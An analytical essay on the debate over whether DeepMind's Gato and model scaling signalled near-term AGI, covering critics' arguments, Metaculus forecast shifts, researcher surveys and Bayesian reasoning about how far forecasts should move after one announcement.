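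One of Marcus's examples was DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which often got the arrangement wrong when asked for a red cube on top of a blue cube. An older model did better on that request. He also pointed to Flash Fill, a spreadsheet feature that learns a pattern from a single example using classical programming, and doubted that any system based purely on deep learning could match it. He wrote that scaling "hasn't worked yet" but might, and he objected mainly to the confidence of people who were sure that it would. He was glad to find that Murray Shanahan, a researcher at DeepMind, also disagreed with them. Shanahan saw "very little in Gato" to suggest that scaling alone would lead to human-level generalisation.

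The inference from "the mistakes are still there" to "size is not curing them" is weak, because mistakes can remain while becoming much rarer. Scott Alexander made this objection on Astral Codex Ten later in 2022, in an exchange about OpenAI's language models. Most of the failures that Marcus had found in GPT-2 were gone in GPT-3, which had about 100 times as many parameters. Marcus accepted that the larger model was more likely to get any given example right, but he thought it had only seen more word sequences and still had no model of the world.

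Marcus offered to bet that he and a colleague, given a day with GPT-4, would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander refused because he expected the same result. The bet could not have settled their disagreement, since some failures would be expected whether the model was missing something or was still too small. A useful bet would have specified in advance a set of questions and a score that a purely scaled-up model could not reach.

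Alexander also doubted that silly mistakes prove an AI lacks a world model. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right compared with GPT-3's 63%, and nobody concludes that a five-year-old lacks some part of the brain that adults have. He roughly guessed that a human brain corresponds to 100 trillion parameters, which would make GPT-3 about a thousand times too small. He called that number irresponsible, and he tested only one child, but his argument depends only on whether reasoning could develop gradually as a network grows.

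He was much less sure of scaling than de Freitas, however. He gave a set of nested probabilities for how people will eventually reach AGI, which can be split into four separate cases:

| How AGI arrives | Probability |
|---|---|
| Deep learning like GPT-3's, with no further major change of approach | 40% |
| The same, with some other major change | 26% |
| The same, with symbolic parts that people deliberately add | 24% |
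| Some other way | 10% |

Only the first row matches "it's all about scale now", and even that row allows for sensors, robot bodies and longer memory. So one of Marcus's best-known critics thought AGI would more likely than not need another major change. The two disagreed mostly about whether the evidence already showed this.

### Concepts that nobody has found yet

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, joined the debate on 17 May. *Human Level AI* (2022), a blog post from the next day, reprints his numbered list of what he considered obvious facts. It begins with his claim that there is no such thing as AGI, because even humans are specialised. He preferred the term "human-level AI" and thought the field was making some progress towards it. He argued that scaling was necessary but not sufficient, because "we are still missing some fundamental concepts". He thought some of these might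 be found soon, but nobody knew how many there were, so nobody could predict how long human-level AI would take.

LeCun and Marcus wanted different things, although their views sound similar here. According to *AGI vs. Human-Level AI* (Choe, 2022), LeCun considered it important that machines learn how the world works as babies do, and that they predict what will happen after an action or a series of actions. He wanted all of this to be compatible with gradient-based learning, the method of gradually adjusting weights that trains today's networks. He mentioned the belief in symbols only as one that, in the words of O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?*, "a few others" held.

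Marcus thought he and LeCun disagreed less than LeCun made it seem. *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?* (Marcus, September 2022) compared LeCun's recent statements with Marcus's own from 2018. In 2018 Marcus had written that deep learning "must be supplemented by other techniques" to reach AGI, and LeCun had called that paper mostly wrong. By 2022 LeCun was also saying that current models lacked essential pieces, though they might be one component of an intelligent system. He and Marcus still disagreed about which pieces were missing.

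LeCun's last step doesn't follow, at least if "predict" includes giving probabilities. A forecaster who doesn't know how many concepts are missing has reason to give a wide forecast, but can still say how wide. Suppose there is an equal chance that one, two or three concepts are missing, that researchers find them one after another, and that each takes ten years on average, with the same chance of success every year. The chance that researchers have found them all is then 33% within 10 years, 59% within 20 and 88% within 40. These inputs are invented, and LeCun could fairly object that nobody has good ones. But anyone whose plans depend on AI has to use some such numbers, even if they never write them down.

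### Six hundred games on one console

In a June essay in Undark, Greene guessed that AGI would come "sometime around the early-to-mid 2100s". He had been vaguer before, writing in his first article that AGI didn't look likely in our lifetimes and in his reply to de Freitas that it was decades, or perhaps centuries, away. His new guess was far later than the median in that summer's survey of researchers but within the range of expert opinion, since even in the 2023 survey, researchers' forecasts left some chance of a date after 2110.

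He defines a general intelligence as one that can learn a new task without someone first collecting examples of it. A system like Gato can only draw on what its training data contained, so he argues that more data would give it more skills but not the ability to learn. Mike Cook, of the research collective Knives and Paintbrushes, made a similar point in a remark that Greene quoted. Cook said that an outsider who sees the list of tasks may assume Gato could also make a cup of tea or easily learn another fifty tasks, but it can't.

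Greene was right about most of what DeepMind had tested, since Gato had trained on nearly all of its tasks. But he went too far in asking for learning "without training". His own example in Undark was a robot that learns tennis by swinging a racket until it gets a feel for the game, which is surely a kind of training. A better version of his requirement is that the machine should collect its own experience and need no more of it than a person would. Gato met neither condition, because it learned by imitating recordings of other programs, which had needed enormous amounts of practice.

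Henney (2022), in *Scaling False Peaks*, thought that the amount of data large language models need suggested a different route to AGI. A person reads and hears about a billion words in a lifetime, and a child hears about ten million before starting to talk. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, or more than two hundred lifetimes of language. Henney compared scaling to climbing a false summit, which looks like the top of the mountain until you reach it. He also observed that growth usually forces a change of design. For example, a small business can run on spreadsheets, but Amazon couldn't run on larger ones. His argument shows that scaling could stop working, but not whether or when it will.

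Greene also argued in Undark that people had once expected many of Gato's tasks to require AGI. Since a fairly simple program could do them, he felt that AGI looked harder than before. Part of this is sound, because passing a test is weaker evidence of general intelligence if the test turns out to be easier than everyone thought. But this only makes the result less encouraging. It is hard to see why success should make AGI look further away than failure would have.

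### Was Gato a "subhuman AGI"?

The most technical argument took place on LessWrong, where many people who worry about AI risk discuss new papers. One member asked whether it was fair to call Gato an AGI, though not a superintelligent one, since it scored at least half as well as an expert on 450 of its 604 tasks. Daniel Kokotajlo said yes, calling it "Sub-human-level AGI".

Another member read the paper to check this claim and defended it. Gato could do a wide range of unrelated tasks, and it could handle new robot tasks after a little fine-tuning. Its design was essentially that of a small language model. If such a simple system worked, a properly optimised one should do much better. The member accepted that Gato was nothing like a human-grade AGI and that calling it any kind of AGI stretched the term.

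Some machine-learning researchers there were baffled by the excitement. One said DeepMind had clearly compressed the skills of hundreds of specialist programs into one network, but thought it had done nothing more, because earlier training on unrelated data had mostly failed to help with new tasks. On this view, Gato was about as general as a folder containing all the specialists and a short script that picks which one to run. A member of DeepMind's safety team was also unsurprised, since a network of that size could use a different tenth of itself for each kind of task.

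Oliver Sourbut made this comparison in *Gato's Generalisation*. DeepMind's Atari programs of 2013 to 2015 needed only about a million parameters per game, learned without demonstrations, and used a quarter as much practice per game as the specialists that Gato imitated. At that size, 604 separate networks would have fewer parameters in total than Gato. This makes Gato's compression less impressive than "600 tasks in one small network" sounds. But many of Gato's tasks are harder than Atari, so the comparison doesn't show that the real specialists would have fewer parameters in total.

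Kokotajlo replied that the folder comparison would fail once training on one task began to help with others. He expected this to happen with larger models and more tasks, and said he would have been a bit surprised to see much of it in a model as small as Gato. Other defenders pointed out that a folder of specialists isn't always available. The expert may be a person, or a search program too slow to use on a real robot. Then a network that can learn from recordings of the expert is useful even if it only copies what the expert does.

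A separate objection was that Gato only imitates. One commenter in the forum's first discussion of the paper compared Gato with Dreamer, an AI that learns a model of its environment and practises inside that model. Gato had no built-in way to try out a plan before acting, so the commenter thought most of the intelligence in a scaled-up Gato would come from the people and programs that supplied its demonstrations. Another replied that a network trained to predict sequences may learn to simulate outcomes without a separate part built for it, and that a model with fixed weights can still learn within its memory. The first commenter agreed that a larger version could learn to simulate outcomes, but expected it to learn this very inefficiently.

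Much of the dispute was about what "AGI" means. Gato was arguably a weak example if the term means a machine that behaves intelligently in many fields, but it was not AGI if the term means a machine that can master unfamiliar ones. Experiments could settle only whether skills transfer to new tasks.

### Experiments that could have settled it

Sourbut wanted DeepMind to test Gato on many more than four new tasks, ideally including some unlike anything in the training data. He wrote that success on these would change his mind substantially, which makes this the most useful of his proposals.

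He also asked DeepMind to compare Gato with its specialist models in size and computation per action. If Gato was more efficient, it would be a valuable method of compression, whether or not it was a step towards general intelligence. He suspected that when earlier training helped, as it sometimes did, most of the benefit came from learning to process images. He suggested checking this by repeating the tests with all images removed. If the benefit remained, his explanation would be wrong.

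Sourbut's last idea was to look inside the network. He guessed that Gato identified the type of task early on and then used a largely separate set of skills for it. If so, a very simple classifier should be able to identify the task from the activity in the network's first few layers. This would be good evidence that Gato distinguishes between its tasks, but weaker evidence that it keeps the skills separate, because a network that shares skills across tasks also has to distinguish a game from a conversation.

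The researcher who compared Gato to a folder proposed a more practical test, which was to fine-tune the specialist model closest to a new task and see whether Gato learned the task faster or better. If it didn't, nobody would have a reason to use Gato, since the specialists had to be trained anyway and fine-tuning one avoids training Gato at all.

Outsiders could do little of this because DeepMind usually keeps its models' weights private, but later work answered part of the question. Szot and colleagues found that their agent did better when they trained it on several domains instead of one, and that starting from a model already trained on web text and images also helped. Both results support Kokotajlo's expectation that skills would begin to transfer, but they come from a different system and don't show what a larger Gato would have done.

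### How the arguments have held up

Nobody has directly tested whether a much larger Gato would approach AGI, at least in public. In the summer of 2022 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said on a podcast that the company was scaling Gato up. But RoboCat, the successor it published a year later, was the same size and was trained only on robot arms. One sceptic on LessWrong had given 95% odds against anyone producing a Gato 100 times larger, arguing that it would be too difficult.

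The wider claim about scaling has held up much better. METR's time horizons for software tasks grew from minutes for GPT-4 to hours for the best models of early 2026, and AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A forecast based on these systems' trouble with red and blue cubes would have predicted far less progress.

People disagree about how much of this is due to scale. Training runs grew enormously, but developers also improved their data and began to reward models for solving problems correctly. De Freitas had asked for better data as well as bigger models, so his full list looks more accurate than his slogan that it was "all about scale now".

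Developers also gave models tools, such as web search and the ability to write and run programs. O'Reilly's article had argued that scale wouldn't help, citing GPT-3's mistakes on basic facts about the United Methodist Church. It asked how many specialised datasets it would take to make a model accurate on every conceivable topic. A model that can look up a fact doesn't need to have memorised it, so such mistakes were fixable, but the article was right that size alone was a poor way to fix them.

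Both sides can claim success when a model runs programs. A program is a set of explicit rules applied to symbols, so a model that writes one to check its arithmetic is combining deep learning with another technique, much as Marcus said it would have to. But the model learned to write code from examples and practice, without anyone building the rules into its network. That fits de Freitas's remark that symbols are "tools in the world" that large networks can create and manipulate. Marcus now looks largely right in his broad claim that deep learning needs help from other techniques, but his more specific claim, that the errors of 2022 showed a need to redesign the models themselves, looks much weaker.

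The best remaining part of his case is about reliability. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will do so 90% of the time. Rare errors can therefore make a very capable model unfit to work alone. The reply is that reliability has been improving along with other capabilities, as the growth of METR's 80% time horizon shows. That is a good answer for software, but it is less convincing for work where no program can check the result, because models have been tested less there and have done worse.

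*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* makes the stronger sceptical claim that language models have made no progress on any of six basic problems: reliability, generalisation, data efficiency, planning at several levels, learning from video and continual learning (learning while in use). This is clearly wrong for reliability and closest to the truth for continual learning, which is also the part of Greene's objection that still stands. GPT-3 could already use a made-up word after reading its definition, with no further training, so learning something new was never as far out of reach as he said. But a model with fixed weights loses what it learns this way once the text is no longer in its memory, unless it has somewhere to store notes.

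LeCun has kept to his position. According to PYMNTS's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Slams Quest for Human-Level Intelligence*, he argued in January 2025 that scaling up text-based models would not be enough. He says they lack an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning, according to The American Bazaar. The mathematics results make his claim about reasoning the hardest to defend, unless he means something much more demanding by the word. Progress in robotics has been slower, which supports his claim about the physical world. It is harder to say whether rewarding models for correct reasoning was one of the missing concepts he had in mind in 2022 or just a better way of training the same networks. Unless he says in advance what would count as a new concept, his view is nearly as hard to refute as the broad version of de Freitas's.

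The argument over Gato's label has returned. *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here* (Duraisamy, 2026) uses "jagged" for systems with expert-level competence at many cognitive tasks but not all, and judges them by what they do instead of what they are. Duraisamy objects to critics who demand a great scientific discovery, arguing that we don't call a physicist unintelligent for not having won a Nobel Prize. His case is far stronger than the one for Gato, which was mediocre at most of what it did. But a machine can meet his definition and still be unable to do much of the work that people do, so someone could accept the definition and, without contradiction, expect human-level AI to take decades more.

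## Did forecasts move after Gato?

In the weeks around Gato's release, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus moved one of their AI dates about three years earlier. The date was for "weakly general AI", a much easier target than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, had asked members when a single system would first pass four tests. The original wording, in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, described such a system as an AGI, but it also said that a typical college-educated person could easily do everything on the list. The system must:

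1. reliably pass for a human in conversation, at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest for chatbots;
2. score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big";
3. match a 75th-percentile student on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
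4. learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", which rules out bundling four separate programs. For example, it should be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem, or name the objects it sees while playing the game.

In April 2022 Ryan Carey warned against reading too much into the Metaculus question, in a comment on Leong's *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022). He wrote that AI had almost solved the question's four tasks already, and that a system that could do all of them still couldn't automate all human work. If he was right about the tasks, much of the remaining doubt was about whether anyone would build one system to do them all. One of the tasks is playing a video game from 1984, which a company that sells a chatbot has little reason to teach it.

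David Johnston, who was forecasting on this question, explained in a comment on Jotto999's post that he had thought combining language with game playing might never become an exciting area of research. In that case, somebody would pass the tests only long after a determined team could have done so. Gato combined the two, so he moved his date from 2034 to 2026. If nothing else in his forecast changed, he had been allowing eight years for a lack of interest. But Gato may explain only part of the change, because he says he defers somewhat to the crowd, whose forecast was still 2042 when he chose 2034.

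This kind of delay hardly matters for HLMI, because survey respondents estimate when machines could do every task, not when somebody will choose to build them. Gato also came nowhere near passing the four tests. Its conversation was too poor, and each of its Atari specialists had practised for 200 million steps, or at least 900 hours of play at 60 frames a second. Forecasters could learn more from Gato about what a leading laboratory wanted to build than about how close the required abilities were.

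### From 2047 to 2029

The crowd's forecast date had already moved a long way in both directions before Gato. Commenters on Leong's post noted a low of 2032 in August 2020 and a high of 2047 in October 2021. The New Savanna blog post *Is the world coming to an end in 2033* (2022) recorded the date on several days in 2022.

| Day of reading | Median date for weakly general AI |
|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 |
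| October 2021 | 2047 |
| Early April 2022 | About 2042 |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 |
| Mid-April 2022 | 2033 |
| 21 April 2022 | 30 January 2032 |
| *12 May 2022* | *DeepMind releases Gato* |
| 19 June 2022 | 9 January 2029 |
| 3 July 2022 | 21 March 2029 |

The largest drop in the forecast, about ten years, came before Gato. Scott Alexander, whom New Savanna quotes, thought it was a response to PaLM, DALL-E 2 and the Chinchilla study, which had all just come out. The forecast fell by about three years between 21 April and 19 June, the closest readings before and after Gato.

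Gato can't account for all three. The date was still falling quickly in late April. On the afternoon of 19 April it went from November to June 2032 in less than three hours, and over the next two days it fell by another four and a half months. Some of the later drop may have been the same reaction continuing, as more members revised their forecasts. DeepMind also released Flamingo, a model that answers questions about images, at the end of April.

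The crowd's date can also change without anybody changing their mind. Basil Halperin pointed out under Leong's post that the number of forecasters on the question had risen from 284 to 354 in a month. If each forecaster gave one year, and all 70 newcomers chose years earlier than the old median, the new median would be the 177th-earliest answer. Since 70 of the answers before it would come from newcomers, it would be the 107th among the original 284, at about their 38th percentile. Metaculus actually combines whole probability curves and gives more weight to recent forecasts, so newcomers could have had a larger effect.

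There were reasons to expect the newcomers to be pessimists. Eliezer Yudkowsky had published a despairing post about AI on LessWrong at the start of April, and Alexander worried about an "information cascade", in which people in a small community adopt each other's views without adding evidence of their own. Another commenter couldn't tell whether the new forecasts were a thoughtful response to the papers or panic. It's also unclear how many people joined after Gato, so the same problem may affect the three-year drop. Johnston's account shows that at least one person changed their forecast because of Gato, and for a good reason, but not how many others did.

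### A forecast about a forecast

Another Metaculus question seems at first to measure Gato's effect. *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) asked members to predict the date for AGI that the site's best forecasters would give two years later. It closed on 26 April 2022, sixteen days before Gato, with a median of May 2035. The answer was June 2030, almost five years earlier and outside the middle half of the members' distribution, which ran from May 2031 to October 2040.

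"AGI" here almost certainly meant the four-test question. That question opened for forecasting on 15 July 2020, while Metaculus' harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), did not open until 23 August. The phrase "developed and demonstrated" also matches the four-test question's original text.

That makes the May 2035 figure look odd, because the crowd on the four-test question had already reached January 2032 by 21 April. More than three years of the five-year gap therefore existed before Gato. Only 81 people had answered the question about top forecasters, and some of them had presumably not looked at it again since PaLM came out. The two figures also describe different groups. On 3 July the top forecasters were more cautious than the whole community, whose date was March 2029, fifteen months earlier than theirs. Measuring the top forecasters' reaction to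 Gato would require their own date from early May, which the question's result doesn't include.

### What researchers said that summer

AI Impacts collected answers to its 2022 survey from 12 June to 3 August, starting a month after Gato. Its first analysis gave a pooled date of 2059 for HLMI, compared with 2061 in 2016. The small difference between these dates does not show that Gato had no effect on researchers' forecasts.

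But the two surveys were six years apart, and comparing them can miss large changes in between. The Metaculus crowd's date was 2032 in both August 2020 and late April 2022, although it had moved fifteen years later and then fifteen years earlier between those readings. Researchers may also have become more doubtful during 2021 and then less so in the spring of 2022, but nobody ran the same survey in April 2022, so we can't tell.

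The respondents also changed between the surveys, and according to Alexander, only about 6% of those in 2022 had also answered in 2016. AI Impacts did contact everyone who had completed the earlier survey and asked them the same questions, so that it could compare the same people over time. That comparison deals with the change of respondents, but it doesn't separate Gato's effect from the effects of AlphaFold, GPT-3, PaLM and everything else that happened in those six years.

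When de Freitas wrote "The Game is Over!", he suggested that Gato should convince researchers that human-level AI was close. It very probably did not convince most of them, because their pooled date in the survey stayed in the late 2050s.

The thirteen-year drop appeared only in the survey that Grace and colleagues ran in October 2023. The 2022 survey also took place after Gato, so researchers who revised their forecasts as soon as they read the paper would already have given their new dates then. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys and are much more likely causes. Seeing those systems may have led some researchers to think more of Gato, but Grace and colleagues didn't ask what had changed their minds.

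Timing alone is weak evidence that Gato changed individual forecasters' views, too. That August, Cotra also moved her forecast to an earlier date, but mainly because she had changed her mind about what the AI would have to do.

### Should the crowd have seen it coming?

Yudkowsky was unimpressed by the move on Metaculus. He wrote on Twitter that other people update in "excruciatingly predictable directions", years after he has done so, and said of the latest news, "I didn't update off this." He also wondered whether Metaculus users would give a saner forecast if they predicted what the site's forecast would be in three years.

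The site had been running a two-year version of that idea, the question about top forecasters, and its crowd gave a date almost five years too late. This partly supports his complaint, but the direction of the crowd's moves wasn't always as predictable as he made it sound. Someone who forecast a date well before the crowd's 2032 in August 2020 would have seen the crowd's date move later over the next fourteen months.

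Jotto999 replied on 20 May, comparing Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps saying that something bad is brewing in the markets but that nobody can know when, and who, after every fall in prices, claims to have been right. Jotto999 argued that to deserve credit, forecasters should publish their predictions in advance, word them clearly enough that people will agree on whether they came true, attach probabilities, and make enough of them to rule out luck. In Jotto999's view, Yudkowsky had not done this for AI timelines, though Jotto999 praised him for making bets with the economist Bryan Caplan and with Paul Christiano.

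Yudkowsky had declined to publish dates because he thought that naming particular years harmed clear thinking and feared that any probabilities he stated would be worse than his intuitions. He also worried that talk of timelines was bad for people's mental health. He would say only that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median well before 2050. Jotto999 answered that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, and that nobody can find out whether their intuitions are any good without testing them. Jotto999 also objected to the mental health argument because Yudkowsky had been telling people for years that they were doomed.

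In the comments on Jotto999's post, Daniel Kokotajlo agreed with Yudkowsky's criticism of the crowd. Gato "just put together components that were already published", so he thought the Metaculus forecast should have moved before anyone assembled them. He also agreed that Yudkowsky barely had a track record and that it was reasonable for outsiders to defer to Metaculus. A participant in another LessWrong discussion, *Gato as the Dawn of Early AGI*, compared the reaction to Gato with the reaction to COVID, arguing that people should have worried about the virus when the early evidence came in, but many waited until the hospitals filled up.

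Johnston's comment was a reply to this argument, and I think it shows where the two sides were talking past each other.

The published components were good evidence about when a unified system would be possible, but much weaker evidence about whether a laboratory would want to build one. Gato provided evidence that one would. Kokotajlo's criticism therefore applies to forecasters who had underrated the components, but not to those who, like Johnston, had mainly doubted that a laboratory would want to build such a system. His argument is stronger for AGI in the broader sense, because there was never much doubt that laboratories wanted to build it.

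None of this supports Yudkowsky's claim to credit. Even if the crowd was late, a reader in May 2022 could not tell someone who had expected Gato from someone who only said so afterwards. One commenter agreed with Jotto999 about this but thought the post focused too much on Yudkowsky, since very few people who argue about AI timelines have a significant track record.

### Both questions since 2022

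Metaculus's harder question, on "general AI", has its own tests, including assembling a model car. The table combines readings from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines*, Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023) and later copies of the site.

| Day of reading | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 24 March 2023 | About mid-2025 | About 2033 |
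| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Spring 2026 | 11 April 2028 | August 2032 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The forecast date for general AI moved about seven years earlier in the five months that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. That was a much bigger change than the one around Gato's release on the easier question of weakly general AI. The date for weakly general AI then began to move later. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026, which has now passed. In each reading from March 2023 to July 2026, forecasters expected weakly general AI in roughly two years.

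The date of the last row is uncertain, because stored copies of Metaculus's list attach both 26 July and 26 October 2026 to the September 2027 figure. October is more plausible, since the site can't have shown both September 2027 and August 2028 as its median in July. If October is right, the crowd gave a 25% chance that the event had happened by 23 September 2026, a month before the reading. This is possible because the question resolves to the day on which someone first publicly described a successful system, even if the judges accept it only later. Both dates are earlier than METR's November study of Anthropic, after which many forecasters revised their timelines, according to thezvi.

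### Why nobody has passed the four tests

Language models far exceed some of the question's requirements. A system that reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad should have no trouble with SAT mathematics. The question remains open because of its other conditions. On a related betting market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025*, one trader bet against it because of the game Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system.

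Montezuma's Revenge is hard to learn because a player must do many things correctly before scoring any points, so random attempts teach a program very little. To meet the benchmark, a general-purpose model would have to learn the game from the screen within 100 hours of play. Before Gato, Johnston doubted that a developer would think this worth attempting. He dropped that doubt because he no longer expected AI to go far past the required abilities before somebody met the benchmark. AI has since done so in mathematics, which makes his earlier doubt look more reasonable now than it did in May 2022.

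A strict judge could reject a perfect score on the SAT condition because the model had probably seen more than nine exams in training. Developers train their models on a large part of the web, which contains many old SAT papers, and they rarely publish a full list of their data. The Loebner contest has also stopped running, so somebody would have to organise an equivalent conversation test.

These obstacles could disappear quickly, because the rules don't require a public demonstration. Metaculus will also accept a developer's confident and credible statement that its existing system can meet the criteria. If people dispute the claim, Anthony and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

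## How far should one announcement move a forecast?

When Gato came out, David Johnston moved his date for weakly general AI eight years earlier, while Daniel Kokotajlo thought forecasters should have moved before then. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows what would justify each reaction. In words, you multiply the old odds by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For the claim that human-level AI is near, the formula is

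P(near | Gato) = P(Gato | near) × P(near) / [P(Gato | near) × P(near) + P(Gato | far) × P(far)]

The vertical bar means "given", and "Gato" means that somebody presents a system like Gato by mid-2022. The formula doesn't measure how impressive the system is. If such a system was equally likely to appear whether human-level AI is near or far, the forecast shouldn't move at all.

Suppose Carla and Dan both start with a 30% chance that human-level AI is near, say within 15 years. Both think that a Gato-like system had an 80% chance of appearing by mid-2022 if so. Carla thinks a laboratory would probably have built one even if human-level AI were far away, so she gives that case 60%. Dan gives it 20%. (All these numbers are invented.)

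| | Chance of a Gato-like system if AI is near | Chance if AI is far | Forecast after Gato | Forecast if no such system had appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 80% | 60% | 36% | 18% |
| Dan | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |

Carla's new forecast is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.42), or about 36%, and Dan's is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. The forecasts differ because Carla and Dan disagree about how likely laboratories would have been to build Gato if human-level AI were decades away, not necessarily about how impressive Gato is.

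De Freitas's excitement makes sense if his numbers were like Dan's. Greene and Kokotajlo were both closer to Carla, although Greene expected AGI after 2100 and Kokotajlo expected it soon. Greene thought a network could collect any number of skills without becoming generally intelligent, so Gato could easily come long before AGI. Kokotajlo thought someone was bound to combine components that were already public. With Carla's numbers, a forecaster who starts at 5% moves to about 7%, and one who starts at 80% moves to 84%. They remain far apart, as they were before Gato.

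Carla's 60% seems more reasonable than Dan's 20%. Gato took little compute to train and mostly used known methods, so a laboratory could have built it whether or not much more progress was coming soon. Dan's best argument is that earlier attempts to train one network on several games had often made it worse at each, so success wasn't guaranteed.

The details of a paper are evidence too. Reed and colleagues found that Gato's earlier training gave mixed results on new tasks. If Dan thinks such results are half as likely if human-level AI is near as if it is far, his forecast falls from 63% to 46%.

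### When a forecast may drift

Before Gato, Carla should have given a 66% chance that such a system would appear. Her forecast would rise to 36% if one appeared and fall to 18% if none did. Weighted by their probabilities, these average out to the 30% she started with, as they must for anyone who follows Bayes' rule. If Carla expected her forecast to be higher next year on average, she would already have a reason to raise it.

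Yudkowsky relied on a stronger version of this idea when he complained that other people update in predictable directions. He thought a sane person's beliefs should follow a "random epistemic walk". *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) replies that only the average expected change has to be zero. A forecaster can know the likely direction in advance if small moves one way are common and large moves the other way are rare.

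Lewis uses the example of the 2022 French presidential election. In January of that year, Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of winning. Someone who agreed with that forecast should have expected the next news to favour Macron more often than not. If good news would raise the forecast to 63% and bad news would lower it to 54%, good news must be twice as likely as bad news for the average to stay at 60%.

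A deadline can have the same effect. A reader commenting on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* gives the example of forecasting whether a ten-sided die, rolled once a day for ten days, will come up 0 at least once. The correct forecast starts at 65%. As long as no 0 appears, it falls every day, to 61% after one roll, 57% after two and 10% before the last.

Under Bayes' rule, new evidence should not change a forecast's mean date on average, but it can change the median year on average. Suppose you roll a 20-sided die until you get a 1. The mean number of rolls is 20 and the median is 14. If the first roll isn't a 1, which happens 95% of the time, the mean rises to 21 and the median to 15. If it is a 1, both fall to 1. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible means still average 20, but the two possible medians average 14.3.

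In the same way, each year without human-level AI tends to push its median forecast date later. But in the spring of 2022 Metaculus users were moving their dates earlier, so the passage of time can't explain the change. Lewis also argues that forecasts of dates often have a long tail of late possibilities and that most news moves the forecast away from that tail, which might explain it.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that present methods are enough for human-level AI. If they are, it arrives between 2030 and 2050. Otherwise, it arrives between 2050 and 2110. If all years within each range are equally likely, the median is 2047. Now suppose a promising new system has a 90% chance of appearing this year if present methods are enough, and a 50% chance if they aren't. The median moves to 2044 if the system appears and to 2071 if it doesn't. The forecaster can therefore be 74% sure that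 the median will move three years earlier, and still be right to say 2047 today.

Several moves in the same direction therefore don't prove that a crowd is slow. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* looked for slowness directly in about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. If a forecast rose one day, it tended to fall slightly the next. Only the largest questions showed some momentum, which disappeared within two days. This is mildly reassuring about Metaculus in general, but the test covered short-term changes on other kinds of question. In June 2022 Astral Codex Ten linked to Lewis's argument as a correction to Alexander, who had been suspicious of a forecast that kept falling.

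The AI forecast had also moved in both directions. Its swing to 2047 and back looks more like overreaction, or a change in who was forecasting, than a crowd adjusting slowly.

Being ahead of the crowd is also weak evidence of skill. Lewis imagines ten questions on which the crowd correctly says 90%, while one person says 99% every time. Nine of the events happen. The overconfident person sees the crowd move towards them nine times out of ten, but has the worse Brier score, 0.098 against 0.090. Forecasters can be too slow to update, but showing this requires a record of poor calibration over many questions.

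### When GPT-5 moved a forecast later

Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research guessed in *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress in 2025* (Greenblatt, 2025) that METR would measure the model's 50% time horizon at 2.75 hours. OpenAI's o3, which was about four months older, had a horizon of 1.5 hours. Greenblatt assumed one doubling since o3, which gave 3 hours, and rounded down. He wrote that a horizon of more than 6 hours would mean relatively fast progress.

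Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives Greenblatt's probabilities that AI will be able to fully automate AI research and development. METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. This was fairly close to Greenblatt's guess, yet he moved his forecasts later.

| Full automation of AI research by | Greenblatt at the start of 2025 | After GPT-5 |
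|---|---|---|
| Start of 2029 | About 25% | About 15% |
| Start of 2033 | About 50% | 45% |

His reason was that he had earlier thought very fast progress in 2025 was plausible, perhaps with an 8-hour horizon by August. Much of his probability for the earliest dates depended on that possibility, and an ordinary result made it much less likely. Lewis describes this pattern, in which the most likely outcome is a mild disappointment and a less likely one would have moved the forecast far in the other direction.

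Greenblatt's odds for the 2029 date fell from 1:3 to about 3:17. He therefore treated the year's evidence as roughly half as likely if automation was coming by then as if it wasn't. Part of the drop may come from the deadline getting closer. If he had spread his original 25% evenly over the four years, seven months without automation would have lowered it to about 22%.

Greenblatt also thought that steady progress had made METR's trend more trustworthy. This was a reason to raise his probability for 2033, but the lack of very fast progress outweighed it. He later told a reader on Redwood Research's blog that most of the update came from 2025 as a whole, and that GPT-5 had just prompted him to write it up.

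The same reader suggested that OpenAI may have been aiming for a cheap model rather than the strongest one it could build. If so, a modest result was likely whether or not human-level AI was close, so it should have moved forecasts less. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, called the model an incremental step that should disappoint only people with unrealistic expectations. Anyone who had already expected an incremental step had little reason to change their forecast.

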